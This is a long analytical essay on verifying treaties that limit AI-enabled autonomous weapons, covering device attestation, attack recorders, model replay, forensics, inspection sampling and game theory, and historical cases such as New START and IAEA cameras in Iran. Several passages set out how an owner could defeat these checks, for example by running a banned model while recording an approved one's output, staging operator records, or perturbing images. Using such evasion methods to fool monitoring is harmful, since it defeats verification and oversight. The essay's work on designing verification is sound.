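*DARPA* (Ibrahim, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2016) describes a protocol, unrelated to the agency of the same name, that treats a device's absence as a sign of possible tampering. An attacker who wants to open a device and extract its keys usually has to switch it off for hours or even weeks. Each device therefore regularly broadcasts a signed and dated "heartbeat", which every other device logs. If opening a device takes at least four hours, hourly heartbeats are frequent enough to reveal its absence. The protocol works even if the attacker captures every device except one.

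With 1,000 drones, these heartbeats create almost a million log entries per round, because each drone has to log the other 999. Kohnhäuser proposes a design, SCAPI, in which the number of messages grows in proportion to the number of devices instead of its square. All healthy devices share a key that a leader regularly replaces. A device that is absent for a whole period misses the new key and can't obtain later ones, so the others exclude it.

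Ibrahim and colleagues accept that lost messages, broken devices and interrupted connections will cause false alarms. All three are constant in war. Jamming lasting one period could make SCAPI exclude healthy drones from their own network, though Kohnhäuser also offers a version that tolerates longer delays. Regular heartbeats would also help an enemy find the drones.

Combat losses also give a cheating state an excuse for missing drones. Suppose a unit has 1,000 drones, and each has a 60 percent chance of not returning within a month. The unit will lose about 600, typically give or take 15 by chance. If the state secretly fits 30 of the surviving drones with a banned model and reports them as lost, the reported total will be about 630. A rival that knew the exact loss rate would find that a little suspicious, but it can't know the rate to within a few percentage points. Some attack drones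 are meant to crash, so their absence doesn't even suggest that something went wrong.

### The relays all belong to one side

SEDA assumes that everyone can trust the operator, who installs the keys and certifies the approved software. Here the operator is the inspected state, which could leave every drone switched off and still report that 440 out of 440 had passed.

The designers assumed an outside attacker. Asokan, Brasser and colleagues list military drones among the devices an attacker might capture, and warn that an attacker with one device's keys could forge results for that device and every device below it in the tree. They suggest having two devices check each one, which protects against one captured device but not against an owner who controls them all. Heartbeats have the same weakness, because they need at least one device that the attacker doesn't control.

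Other designs change who does the checking. In *SAFEd* (Visintin, Conti and Toffalini, 2019), devices check each other without an outside verifier and store copies of the reference values across the network. The design worked in simulations of up to 10,000 devices. It could help an army find hacked drones after losing contact with headquarters, but it gives a rival nothing to check. *SCRAPS* (Petzi, Ben Yahya and colleagues, 2022) notes that a central verifier is a problem when the parties are suspicious of each other, and instead uses a proxy that they need not trust. The proxy may settle who examines the evidence, but an owner who controls the devices' keys could still supply false evidence.

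The two states would do better to use individual reports instead of totals. Each drone's chip could sign its own report with a key that the verifying state had registered. Other drones relaying the report could lose or delay it but couldn't change it without detection. With the 476-byte format suggested earlier for one-way channels, reports from 440 drones come to about 209 KB, so adding up the results along the way saves little data. However, the verifying state could count the drones that report, and the evidence would still depend on a chip in the owner's possession.

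*TOCTOU Resilient Attestation for IoT Networks* explains that if devices are checked at different times, good results from all of them don't show that the whole network was ever in a good state. An owner of 60 launchers could load the approved model onto ten at a time, just before they were checked, while the other 50 used a banned one. The states could prevent this by requiring all the launchers to measure themselves in the same minute, so that the owner would have to stop using the banned model on all of them at once.

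### What was loaded and what ran

A matching hash shows which program the drone loaded. But an attacker who exploits a flaw in that program can make its instructions run in the wrong order, or change a value such as a target coordinate, without changing the stored program. *OAT*, a system for small embedded devices, is designed to prove that neither has happened, a property called "operation execution integrity".

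A common method is to record the path that a program takes. Whenever the program reaches a branch, extra code adds the choice b_i to a running hash:

p_i = H(p_(i−1) ‖ b_i)

The verifier compares the final value with those that legitimate runs can produce. For example, a checkpoint program that confirms an officer's authorisation before releasing a weapon will produce a different value if an attacker makes it jump straight to the release. Changing a coordinate may not change the path the program takes, so the device also has to protect or record important data.

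Checking a drone's software must not disturb its flight. A flight controller that adjusts its motors 400 times a second has 2.5 milliseconds for each adjustment. *ARI* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a system for attesting how real-time missions run. The researchers tested it on five platforms and asked 21 developers to try it. *ARTO* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests a method on the autopilots of robotic vehicles. The method worked against both altered execution paths and altered data, stayed within the vehicles' real-time limits and took less time than earlier methods. *Provable Execution in Real-Time Embedded Systems* (Joia Neto, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, 2025) addresses how to prove that a particular piece of software ran on a small real-time chip. Such a proof could show that a sensor reading came from the approved code.

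This research suggests that a vehicle can attest to what it ran without losing control, at least when the software is an ordinary program. But an image-recognition network does much the same multiplications whether the camera shows a tank or a bus, so the path through the program reveals almost nothing about why it chose a target. Run-time attestation is therefore more useful for the checkpoint than for the AI model. It could show that the checkpoint received an officer's command before releasing the weapon, and an attack recorder could store that result.

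The evidence also has to arrive in time. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (2026) uses a driving simulation and measurements from real security chips to study vehicles that communicate with roadside equipment, and whether evidence is valid, recent and complete before a physical deadline. The time between attestations mattered about as much as the delay in making a decision. A vehicle moving at 20 metres per second and checked every 30 seconds can travel 600 metres on old evidence.

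A weapon could use this idea without sending anything to the rival state. The checkpoint could block any command to fire unless it had measured the targeting model within, say, the last ten seconds. Inspectors would then need to confirm only that the checkpoint contained this rule. But soldiers would worry that a failed measurement might disable their weapon during a fight, and a state preparing for war would be tempted to remove the rule.

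### Software updates in the field

An army that meets a new kind of jamming or decoy wants new software quickly, and every update changes the hash. Asokan, Nyman and colleagues (2018), in *ASSURED*, describe a secure way to deliver updates to large numbers of small devices:

1. The manufacturer signs the hash of the new software, together with limits such as which models may install it.
2. A distributor passes the update on. Nobody has to trust the distributor.
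3. A controller, who is responsible for the devices in one area, checks the update and decides whether and when to install it.
4. The device checks the manufacturer's signature and the limits, then installs the software.
5. The device sends the controller signed evidence that the new software is in place.

The controller does most of the computationally demanding checks. On an 800 MHz board, the device took 2.56 milliseconds to check an update's authorisation, compared with 14.57 milliseconds under TUF, an established update system. On a 25 MHz chip, the same check took 1.8 seconds, compared with 10.7 under TUF. Producing the evidence took about another half a second.

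Sending the update can take much longer than checking it. Kohnhäuser measured 35 kilobits per second between neighbouring devices in a small low-power radio network. At that speed, a 50 MB model would take more than three hours to reach the next drone, so crews would probably load it by cable before take-off. His update scheme stops devices from communicating with any neighbour running old software. That is good practice for factory sensors, but in a battle it could cut off a drone that had missed one update.

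In ASSURED, the proof of installation goes to the owner's own controller. The verifying state could be included in three ways.

The strictest method is advance approval. The verifying state examines each version and adds its own signature, and devices install only software that both states have signed. If an examination takes 30 days and the drone unit produces a new version every 14 days, two newer versions will be waiting by the time one is approved. The verifying state can also block a software fix by delaying its examination, and no army would accept that from a state it expected to fight.

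A signed update list lets the owner update its drones without waiting for permission. The owner adds the hash of each new version to a tamper-evident list and sends the entry to the verifying state before any device installs the software. Devices accept only versions on the list. The verifying state can then match a drone's report to a declared version, and the owner can't later invent a version to explain a report that doesn't match. But the verifying state doesn't know what the software does, so a dishonest owner could list a banned model. The list also reveals how often the owner updates its drones, and a burst of new versions might suggest a coming attack.

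Under delayed disclosure, the owner hands over a hash of the software now and lets inspectors examine the software itself after, say, six months, when most of the drones that used it are gone and its flaws are less useful to an enemy. The drawback is that the verifying state discovers a violation late. Mittelsteadt quotes the American arms negotiator Paul Nitze, who wanted verification to detect any militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively". A six-month delay fails that test if the war lasts six weeks, but the prospect of inspection may still deter a state that expects to need the agreement afterwards.

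The states could require advance approval for the checkpoint program, which should rarely change, and use a signed list with delayed disclosure for the navigation and recognition models behind it. The drone unit could then update its models every two weeks without seeking approval, and the rival state would already have examined the code that controls who can fire. This division works only for weapons with a separate command to fire, so it excludes drones that crash into their targets.

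## Can records of attacks be checked afterwards?

Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, proposed checking attacks after they happen, because an army can change a weapon's software minutes after inspectors leave but can't change what the weapon has already done. They wrote for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of researchers who want a treaty against weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision.

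Such a treaty would still allow remotely controlled weapons, which can look exactly like autonomous ones. Converting one into the other might take only a software switch. A ban on all armed vehicles without crews would be easier to verify, because inspectors could look for bomb bays and gun mounts. But about 40 countries already own armed drones and won't give them up soon, according to Altmann's *Verification Is Possible* (2024), which restates the proposal.

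Altmann has two objections to inspecting the software instead. Armed forces would find it far too intrusive, and even if inspectors found nothing wrong, the owner could quickly upload a version that attacks autonomously. Mittelsteadt's checkpoint program makes inspection less intrusive, because inspectors read only the code that controls firing, but the owner could still change the software afterwards.

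### One attack, step by step

The scheme uses two kinds of recorder. Black boxes hold the full records of each attack, which stay with the inspected state. Glass boxes, so called because anyone may examine their hardware and software, store only hashes and times. One glass box is on the operator's console and another is on the weapon.

The console's full record includes the video and data the operator saw, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander. The weapon separately records events such as a missile launch. An international treaty organisation registers the weapons, inspects the glass boxes and collects their contents.

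Suppose an operator at a base uses an armed drone to attack a truck on 3 May:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | The console record begins, with the truck on screen |
| 14:02:31 | The operator selects the truck |
| 14:02:40 | The operator gives the order to fire, and the console's glass box notes the time |
| 14:02:41 | The drone's glass box detects the launch, notes the time and stores a hash of the drone's data |
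| 14:02:45 | The console record ends. Its glass box stores a hash of the record and sends the hash and the time of the order to the drone's box |
| 20 June | Inspectors copy the contents of both boxes |
| 12 November | The treaty organisation asks for the full records |

The organisation can then make four checks:

- **The hashes.** If the November records match the hashes copied in June, nobody has altered them since 20 June. If the glass boxes worked properly, nobody has altered them since the attack.
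- **The order of events.** The command came before the launch, so it could have caused the launch. If the drone had fired first, it would have fired without that command.
- **The link.** The drone's box contains the console's hash, so this drone and this console were in contact at about the time of the attack.
- **The content.** The video shows that someone watched the truck for 30 seconds before ordering the attack, and the codes show who was responsible.

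The second check depends on accurate clocks. An ordinary quartz clock can drift by 1.7 seconds a day, which is more than the time between this command and this launch. The third check's weakness is that the console's hash arrives after the missile has left. A small change would fix both problems. The console could sign the command to fire, and the drone's box could record the arrival of that command and the launch on the same clock.

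Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible, since armed forces already record their remote attacks. Storage would cost little. Two 35-second video streams at 10 megabits per second take up about 88 MB, so the records of 10,000 attacks would fit on a one-terabyte disk.

### Weapons that destroy themselves

An attack drone that crashes into its target destroys its own recorder, so Altmann proposes that such a drone immediately send its pre-attack data to the control station, which stores the data and computes both hashes.

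This keeps the data but loses the comparison between two separate boxes, because both hashes now come from equipment at the same station. It also requires a working link, so it suits drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which can send data until impact. If a drone switches to onboard guidance after jamming, its record would show a human choosing a target, but not whether the drone hit that target or picked another in the last kilometre.

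### Could a state cheat?

The simplest way to cheat is to attack with an unregistered weapon or to disconnect the glass box. Gubrud and Altmann rely on inspectors to check that the boxes work and are properly installed, and on boxes that can detect firing without a signal from the weapon. They also argue that developing powerful autonomous weapons would require extensive testing, which a state would struggle to hide.

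The victims of an attack can also report it, which provides a check that software attestation lacks. Suppose one side counts 200 drone strikes in a week and the other side's boxes contain records of 188. The missing 12 could be unrecorded attacks, or they could be missiles or shells that witnesses mistook for drones. The organisation can use the discrepancy to decide where to look, though it doesn't prove a violation. Altmann would also collect witness accounts and search the internet.

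Staged records are harder to deal with. A drone's computer could choose the target and light a lamp on the console, and a soldier could press the button whenever the lamp came on. The record would then accurately show a person giving the command before the launch. Gubrud and Altmann's proposed standards would forbid this, because they require the commander to have enough information to judge the target without relying on a machine's assessment. An inspector could see from the video whether the commander had that information, but not whether anyone used it to judge the target.

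The army could also fake the video. It would have to do so within seconds, before the glass box hashed the record, but it could prepare footage of someone's hands in advance. AI video tools have made convincing footage much easier to produce than in 2013. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command. They suggest giving the operator and the commander physical keys that the weapon needs to operate, though a cheating army could leave the keys in the console.

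Workload is harder to fake. If five operators carry out 40 attacks in ten minutes, they can give each one an average of 75 seconds of attention. With 400 attacks, the average falls to 7.5 seconds. Altmann suggests investigating reactions that seem too fast for a human and swarms that split into more independent groups than the available operators could control.

A genuine record can also leave out an AI model's role in choosing the target. The console record starts just before the operator selects the target. If an AI model had picked that truck out of 10,000 vehicles the same morning, the record might show only a human confirming its choice. For AI that recommends targets, the states would have to start the record much earlier.

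### Lost weapons and closed records

If the enemy shoots down a drone after it fires, inspectors lose the drone's glass box and with it the independent record of the launch time. A cheating state could falsely report a drone as lost to get rid of an inconvenient box. But if the enemy recovers the wreck, it may also recover the glass box, so the owner can no longer safely omit that attack from its records. The enemy would then also have the drone's black box, so its contents should be encrypted.

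A state may also refuse to open a record, perhaps because the video would reveal how well a secret camera works at night. Gubrud and Altmann would let the state reveal selected details to the treaty organisation. This would be easier if the state hashed the video, the commands and the identities separately, because it could then open the commands and keep the video closed. The organisation would learn when someone gave the order, but not whether that person could see the target.

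Altmann's main answer to the risk of refusal is that states would want to prove their compliance. Gubrud and Altmann add that the records would help states refute false accusations. These are good reasons for an honest state to open most records, but a guilty state could refuse and cite secrecy, just as an honest one could. Altmann acknowledges that nobody knows whether states will release original records. A treaty would at least need to say how many refusals count as a violation.

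The long delay is deliberate, because monitoring attacks as they happen could hamper military operations and give an enemy useful information. Altmann would wait until a record no longer matters to the fighting, which he expects to take months, though probably not much more than a year. The organisation would then choose records to check, either at random or in response to a specific suspicion. Inspectors would find some violations sooner, because they could see a launch without a console hash, or one that came before the command, as soon as they downloaded the data from the boxes. Staged attacks might remain hidden until after the war.

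Until that first download, the glass box is the only protection against tampering. Inspectors may find it hard to visit bases during a war, so Altmann suggests that control stations could copy their hashes to a national server, from which the organisation could download them remotely. With daily downloads, a state would have a day to alter the evidence instead of several weeks.

A thief who stole the organisation's database could learn from the recorded times which consoles were busiest, when they were active, and how many attacks each had ordered. Gubrud and Altmann write that the thief would get only gibberish, but that is true only of the hashes. A state could hide these patterns by combining a day's entries into one hash, but inspectors would then have to open records to check the order of events.

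In their 2013 paper, Gubrud and Altmann call the technical scheme a conceptual sketch. They thought that, together with inspections and investigations, it would be enough to verify a ban on autonomous weapons aimed at people and non-strategic military targets, but that strategic weapons might need stronger measures. In 2024 Altmann called for simulations of the glass boxes and their communications, rules for weapons that destroy themselves, and a systematic study of cheating. He also wanted states to test hardware together, as some have done for nuclear disarmament. The scheme is plausible, but it has not been tested against a determined state.

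### Running the recorded inputs again

Gubrud and Altmann designed their scheme to prove human control, so it doesn't identify the AI model on a weapon. An operator could approve a target that a banned model had recommended, and the attack would pass all four checks. The states could add a signed measurement of the model to each record, but the measurement would again depend on a chip in the owner's possession.

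They could also run the recorded inputs through the disclosed model and check whether it gives the recorded decision. This is an inference from combining Altmann's scheme with Cankaya's design for data centres, which reruns a sample of a model's work in a sealed room. Altmann does not propose this check himself.

The record would need the exact images that the model received, because the compressed video shown to an operator has slightly different pixels. It would also need the settings, the software version and any data the model kept from earlier images. An uncompressed image of 640 by 640 pixels takes about 1.2 MB, so thirty seconds at 30 images a second comes to about 1.1 GB. A reusable drone could easily store that much. An attack drone would need about half an hour to send it over a 5 Mbit/s link, so it could send only a few images before impact.

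Rounding errors matter less for image recognition than for a language model. If an image-recognition model assigns 91 percent confidence to an object being a tank, and the threshold for recommending an attack is 80 percent, a tiny rounding error will not change the recommendation. It could change it if the confidence were 80.0001 percent, so the states would have to treat such cases as inconclusive.

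A matching decision is weak evidence that the approved model was running, because different models often make the same decision. If a banned model matches the approved one on 95 percent of images, one replay has a 5 percent chance of exposing it, and fifty independent replays have a 92 percent chance. Comparing exact confidence scores would be a much better test, since two different models will rarely produce scores that match to every digit.

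But an owner could run both models on the drone, let the banned one choose the target and record only the approved one's output. Replay would match the record every time. The cheating would become visible only when the models disagreed and someone knew what the weapon had actually done. For example, the record might show that the approved model classified a vehicle as a bus and recommended against an attack, although witnesses had seen a missile hit it.

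The owner could also alter the images. Changes too small for a person to notice can make an image model give a chosen answer, and someone with a copy of the model can calculate these changes quickly. Replay therefore can't prove that the disclosed model was in control. It is more useful for catching a careless swap or investigating a mistaken attack. Even then, the rival's computers would have to process images from the owner's sensors, which the owner might refuse to allow.

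### Wreckage and behaviour

Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, proposes gathering evidence that requires less cooperation from the owner. He argues that arms control traditionally looks for evidence that weapons are being made or bought, which works for nuclear weapons because they require specialised materials and equipment. Building a simple autonomous weapon takes only basic programming skills, so he would look instead at how states use weapons in combat.

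Part of the evidence is how the weapons behaved. Sensors might show that a weapon reacted faster than a human could, or that hundreds of drones adapted together to unexpected events. Kallenborn notes that large numbers of drones alone prove little, because the drones could be following pre-programmed GPS routes.

The remaining evidence comes from wreckage. Russia and Ukraine have each built and fielded more than a million drones, and the enemy obtains many of those they lose. Investigators may be able to recover flight logs, images and video from them, and trace their components. Kallenborn would treat a drone's lack of any means of receiving remote commands as strong evidence that it operated autonomously, and its lack of a specialised AI chip as strong evidence that it could not have.

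Both inferences seem too strong. A drone that flies to fixed coordinates doesn't choose a target, but it needs no receiver either. Mittelsteadt warns that small drones might manage with ordinary processors, which counts against the second inference.

A wrecked drone could provide more direct evidence if the two states have disclosed their models. If its storage were intact and readable, investigators could hash the model's weights and compare the result with the reference value, without needing the owner's permission or a signature from the drone's chip. If 5 percent of a fleet carried a banned model and investigators could read the storage of 40 randomly recovered drones, they would have about an 87 percent chance of finding the banned model on at least one.

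Reading the storage is the difficult part. Kallenborn warns that sophisticated military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves, and that investigators know less about their hardware than about commercial models. A state that captures a drone could also load a banned model onto it and accuse its rival. A neutral laboratory could examine the drone, but it would still need to know who had handled the drone beforehand.

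Such evidence can be disputed. A UN report in 2021 alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had hunted down retreating soldiers in Libya. The head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used it that way, but acknowledged that Turkish platforms could do so. Kallenborn thinks forensics, combined with intercepted communications and other intelligence, could provide useful clues and deter the worst violations, but he does not expect it to settle every such case or stop all use of autonomous weapons. A suspicious wreck could also give the treaty organisation a reason to ask for a particular attack record.

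### Where the talks on autonomous weapons stand

Glass boxes need an agreed rule to check against, and states don't have one. States have held formal talks in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025, *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*). On 4 September 2026 the convention's expert group adopted a set of elements for a possible agreement. At a meeting the following week, Austria complained that important paragraphs had disappeared, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). Russia said each state should decide how humans control its weapons.

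The review conference in November left open whether any future rules would be legally binding. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them (Farge, 2026, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*). The convention has 128 members and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement, according to ABC News.

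Verification has received little attention in these talks. In 2024 Altmann found it striking that the subject was much less prominent than in earlier arms control debates. The expert group's draft of December 2025 (GGE on LAWS, *Rolling text*, 2025) doesn't provide for international inspections. Under it, states would review the legality of their own weapons, investigate their own incidents and share their practices voluntarily. The chair's summary of the final elements in September 2026 doesn't mention verification.

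The December draft also doesn't require a human command for every attack, which is the rule that Gubrud and Altmann wanted to check. It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and would allow autonomous weapons that can comply with the laws of war. Glass boxes might still be useful, because the draft says that states should limit the duration, area and number of autonomous attacks. If a commander authorised a drone to make three attacks within two hours, its glass box could reveal a fourth attack or a late one.

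States could try the recorders before they agree on any treaty. Altmann suggests using them as a confidence-building measure, in which a trusted intermediary would hold the hashes and confirm on request that a recording is authentic.

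## How much do periodic inspections prove?

Someone has to collect the attack records and occasionally check the seals, registers and signing chips described earlier. Inspectors on a base can also search for a second computer, follow a cable to its end and watch a launcher respond to a nonce they have just supplied, none of which is possible through messages from the base. But they can see only what is there on the day of the visit.

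### One visit, step by step

No treaty describes a visit to check AI software. The nearest model is New START, under which American and Russian inspectors picked a missile at short notice and counted its warheads. Suppose a state has registered 5,000 mobile launchers, with 125 at each of 40 bases. A visit to one base could combine New START's practice with the methods described earlier:

1. The verifying state names the base, and the owner stops all traffic in and out.
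2. On arrival, each side picks a long random number and gives the other a hash of it. Both then reveal their numbers, which together select 16 launchers from the register. Neither side can steer the choice.
3. At each launcher, the inspectors compare the numbers on the vehicle and its signing chip with the register, and the seals with photographs from the last visit.
4. They check that no cable leads away from the launcher. The owner shields its radios, so that the crew can't forward the challenge to another computer.
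5. An inspector holds up a nonce, printed as a square barcode, to a small camera on the launcher. The launcher restarts, measures its software and signs the result together with the nonce.
6. The launcher displays its reply as another barcode. Both sides scan it, check the signature and compare the hash with the reference value.
7. The chip signs its entry count, and the owner hands over the log, or only the log's root if the entries are to stay closed.
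8. Both sides sign a one-page record for each launcher. The inspectors leave with those pages and the agreed logs, and their scanners stay on the base.

A short cable would also work, but a barcode lets the owner see all the data that passes. The 476-byte report suggested earlier fits in one barcode. The scanners stay behind because equipment that has been near a weapon could hold more information than the two sides agreed to share. In a similar compromise, New START let the host cover the warheads as long as inspectors could still count them, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

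### The day of the visit and the days before it

If all 16 launchers pass, the verifying state knows that they loaded the approved software that afternoon. This evidence still depends on the signing chip, but it is better than a remote report because the inspectors saw which machine responded and what was connected to it.

An inspection proves much less about the previous three months than about the day it takes place. Inspections on 1 March and 1 June could both find no banned model even if every launcher had one in April.

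Short notice helps less with software than with missiles. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention can begin within 12 hours of notification, and that the inspected state can't refuse it. If reloading a launcher's software takes ten minutes, ten crews could restore the approved model on all 125 launchers in a little over two hours. Taking extra warheads off a missile, by contrast, needs heavy equipment and may be visible to satellites.

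Inspectors can learn about the time between visits only from what they find when they arrive. The offline log should show every measurement since the last visit, and an intact seal suggests that nobody has opened the case. Inspectors could also replace a few signing chips and dismantle the old ones with both sides watching. This would reveal whether the owner had drilled into those chips, but not whether the owner had extracted the keys without leaving a mark.

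### How many launchers to check

Suppose the fleet has N launchers, of which D carry altered software, and inspectors check n of them at random. The chance that they miss every altered launcher is

P(miss) = C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. To find how many checks are needed, a good approximation is

n ≈ (1 − β^(1/D)) × (N − (D − 1)/2)

where β is the chance of a miss that the verifying state will accept. For 95 percent confidence, β is 0.05. With 50 altered launchers among 5,000, this gives

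n ≈ (1 − 0.05^(1/50)) × (5,000 − 24.5) ≈ 0.0582 × 4,975.5 ≈ 290

With only five altered launchers, the number rises to about 2,250, almost half the fleet.

| Altered launchers | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one | Checks for a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 29 | 3 |
| 50 | 290 | 23 |
| 5 | 2,253 | 219 |
| 1 | 4,750 | 1,000 |

New START allowed 18 inspections a year. At that rate, 290 checks would require inspectors to examine about 16 launchers per visit, which a few teams could reasonably do in a day. For 2,250 checks, they would have to examine all 125 launchers at every base they visited.

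The right-hand column matters because deterrence may not need a 95 percent chance of detection. Suppose a state gains G from undetected cheating and loses L if caught. It expects to lose by cheating if the chance of detection is above G/(G + L). If L is four times G, a 20 percent chance is about enough, and 23 checks will deter a state from altering 50 launchers. But nobody outside the government concerned knows G or L.

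Periodic inspections can make it risky to alter a whole brigade's software, but they are a poor way to find a handful of altered launchers, and for some weapons a handful is enough to matter.

### Launchers that a random draw can't reach

The formula assumes that every altered launcher is on the register and that each one is equally likely to be picked. A cheating state would try to break both assumptions.

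If a state keeps 50 extra launchers off the register, inspectors can check all 5,000 registered ones, however often, and find nothing. To deal with this, New START required a unique identifier for every missile and bomber, and 48 hours' notice from Russia before a new solid-fuelled missile left the factory at Votkinsk. A missile found without a declared identity would have been a violation in itself. The same rule could work for large launchers from a few known factories, but it would be much weaker for cheap, mass-produced drones.

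Exemptions also weaken inspections. Suppose the owner may declare 10 percent of its 5,000 launchers unavailable because they are on exercise or under repair. It could hide all 50 altered launchers among those 500. The verifying state could insist on checking every exempted launcher later, but by then the owner could have restored the original software.

The launchers checked during base visits also aren't a random sample. If the owner spreads the 50 altered launchers evenly over 40 bases, 18 visits with 16 checks each will find at least one about 95 percent of the time. If it puts all 50 at one base, the same number of checks will find one only about 45 percent of the time, because inspectors would almost certainly find one at that base but have only an 18 in 40 chance of visiting it.

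Visiting more bases and checking fewer launchers at each would fix this. If inspectors checked seven launchers at each of the 40 bases, for 280 checks in total, the chance of detection would be well above 90 percent in either case. But governments find it easier to allow more checks on a base they have already opened than to open more bases.

Inspecting more launchers also can't make up for a check that doesn't work. An owner who can make one altered launcher pass can make them all pass, so the verifying state might check the entire fleet and still not learn whether any launcher was altered.

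### When should inspectors come?

Mathematicians have studied this question as a game between an inspector and a possible cheat since the early 1960s, when Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation analysed how to spread a limited number of inspections over time.

In the simplest case, a treaty allows one inspection in two months, and the owner can cheat once, in either month. Cheating without being caught is worth 1 to the owner, getting caught −1, and staying honest 0. The inspectors catch the owner only if they visit in the month it cheats.

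Let p be the chance that they come in the first month. If the owner cheats in the first month, it can expect

−p + (1 − p) = 1 − 2p

If the owner waits, then with probability p the inspectors have already used their visit, and the owner can cheat safely in the second month. Otherwise the visit is still to come, and the owner stays honest. Waiting is therefore worth p. The inspectors do best when waiting and cheating in the first month are equally attractive to the owner, so 1 − 2p = p, and p is one third.

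Inspectors should usually hold the visit back, because it no longer deters cheating once they have used it. Even with the best timing, the owner can expect to gain one third by cheating.

It works better for the states to toss a coin at the start of each month to decide whether there will be a visit, with the owner learning the result only when the inspectors arrive. The average is still one visit every two months, but whenever the owner cheats, it has an even chance of getting caught, and its expected gain is zero. Under a fixed annual quota, like New START's, the owner knows that once the visits are used up, it has nothing more to fear until the new year. However, coin tosses will produce many visits in some years and very few in others, which a treaty's negotiators may find hard to justify at home.

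Random timing can also leave longer gaps between visits, which is a drawback when speed matters. On a fixed 90-day schedule, inspectors never leave a base unvisited for more than 90 days. If visits are completely random and 90 days apart on average, there is about a 14 percent chance that nobody comes for 180 days.

With a trustworthy log, a visit in the second month also reveals cheating in the first. The inspectors could always come at the end and still detect any cheating. They would need earlier visits only to detect it in time to respond.

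### New START: eighteen visits a year, then none

The New START treaty took effect in February 2011 and capped each country at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. It provided for 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at places that held only non-deployed ones.

Inspecting one missile per visit gave a small sample. If a country had put extra warheads on 20 of its 400 deployed missiles, then by the formula above, ten random picks would have had only about a 40 percent chance of including at least one of them. This was acceptable under the treaty because each side also had satellites, a database of the other's missiles and notices of their movements. A state that verifies software has almost no comparable sources of information.

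The United States and Russia agreed to pause inspections in 2020 because of COVID-19, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. The United States tried to restart them in the second half of 2022, but Russia refused. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine, though it promised to keep to the numerical limits. The United States then withheld its own data and barred Russian inspectors. Inspections never resumed, so New START went without them for more than the last five of its 15 years in force.

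According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's fact sheet *The End of New START*, the State Department detected no Russian breakout from the treaty's main limits. But in three consecutive annual reports it could not confirm that Russia had stayed within the warhead limit, mainly because there were no inspections. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an assessment that Russia may have slightly exceeded the limit during parts of 2024.

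Without the inspection visits, American intelligence could probably have noticed a large build-up but not a small excess.

The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to observe the limits for another year without verification, and the United States did not respond before the deadline.

### Camera recordings in Iranian custody

In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the extra monitoring it had accepted under the 2015 nuclear deal. It then agreed with the IAEA that the agency's cameras would keep running but the recordings would stay in Iran under seal. Inspectors serviced the equipment every three months. They could see the recordings only if Iran and the other parties restored the deal, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Avoids IAEA Censure*.

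The recordings were in effect an offline log, meant to preserve what the IAEA calls continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of activity at a site.

The camera record was interrupted within months, on 23 June 2021, when an apparent sabotage attack damaged cameras at a workshop in Karaj that made centrifuge parts. Iran blamed Israel for the attack, removed the cameras and did not let the IAEA examine them until 4 September. One camera's storage unit was missing, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute*. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, doubted that it had simply vanished. An unnamed Iranian official said the attack had destroyed it (Tasnim News Agency's *Official Rejects IAEA's Account of Camera Memory at Iran's Nuclear Site*).

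Either account could be true, and nothing in the arrangement could show which one was. The IAEA installed new cameras at Karaj in December 2021, but it couldn't be certain that the workshop had made nothing before then.

On 8 June 2022 Iran announced that it would remove the equipment, including 27 cameras. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) warned that the agency could tolerate a gap in monitoring of three to four weeks at most. After that, it would need much stricter measures to check Iran's declarations. The gap lasted far longer, and the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) said that the agency would never be able to restore its knowledge of how many centrifuges Iran had made.

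A seal on a box of recordings can't stop the owner from refusing to open it, and it doesn't help if the box is gone. The release of the Iranian recordings also depended on a political deal that had little to do with their contents, and the parties never restored that deal.

Software logs are tiny, so the owner could encrypt the log, give the verifying state a copy at every visit and keep only the key. The owner could still refuse to hand over the key, but if it kept several copies of the key, it could no longer claim that an explosion had destroyed the evidence. The owner would risk the verifying state one day breaking the encryption.

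### Counting American weapons in Ukraine

The United States tracks some of the weapons it gives to other countries to make sure nobody diverts them. For the most sensitive items, such as Javelin and Stinger missiles and night-vision devices, officials must check serial numbers within 90 days of arrival and then every year. Ukraine was a partner that wanted more weapons and had strong reason to cooperate, so its case shows how well periodic checks work in a war when the inspected side is willing.

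At first they worked badly. By 2 June 2023, checks were overdue on more than $1 billion of the $1.7 billion of closely monitored equipment, or 59 percent by value, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles* (2024). The evaluators also drew random samples totalling 303 items from the Defense Department's database:

| Finding for the 303 items | Number | Share |
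|---|---|---|
| American staff had checked the item inside Ukraine | 15 | 5% |
| American staff had checked it in a neighbouring country | 47 | 15% |
| Ukrainian forces had checked it | 73 | 24% |
| A check was overdue on 1 April 2023 | 192 | 63% |

The main reasons were that there were too few staff, they couldn't travel freely, and the department had no procedure for monitoring in a war zone until December 2022. Even confirming an item's identity could be difficult. In 2020 the office had found that serial-number stickers on some night-vision devices had become illegible or fallen off, especially in combat.

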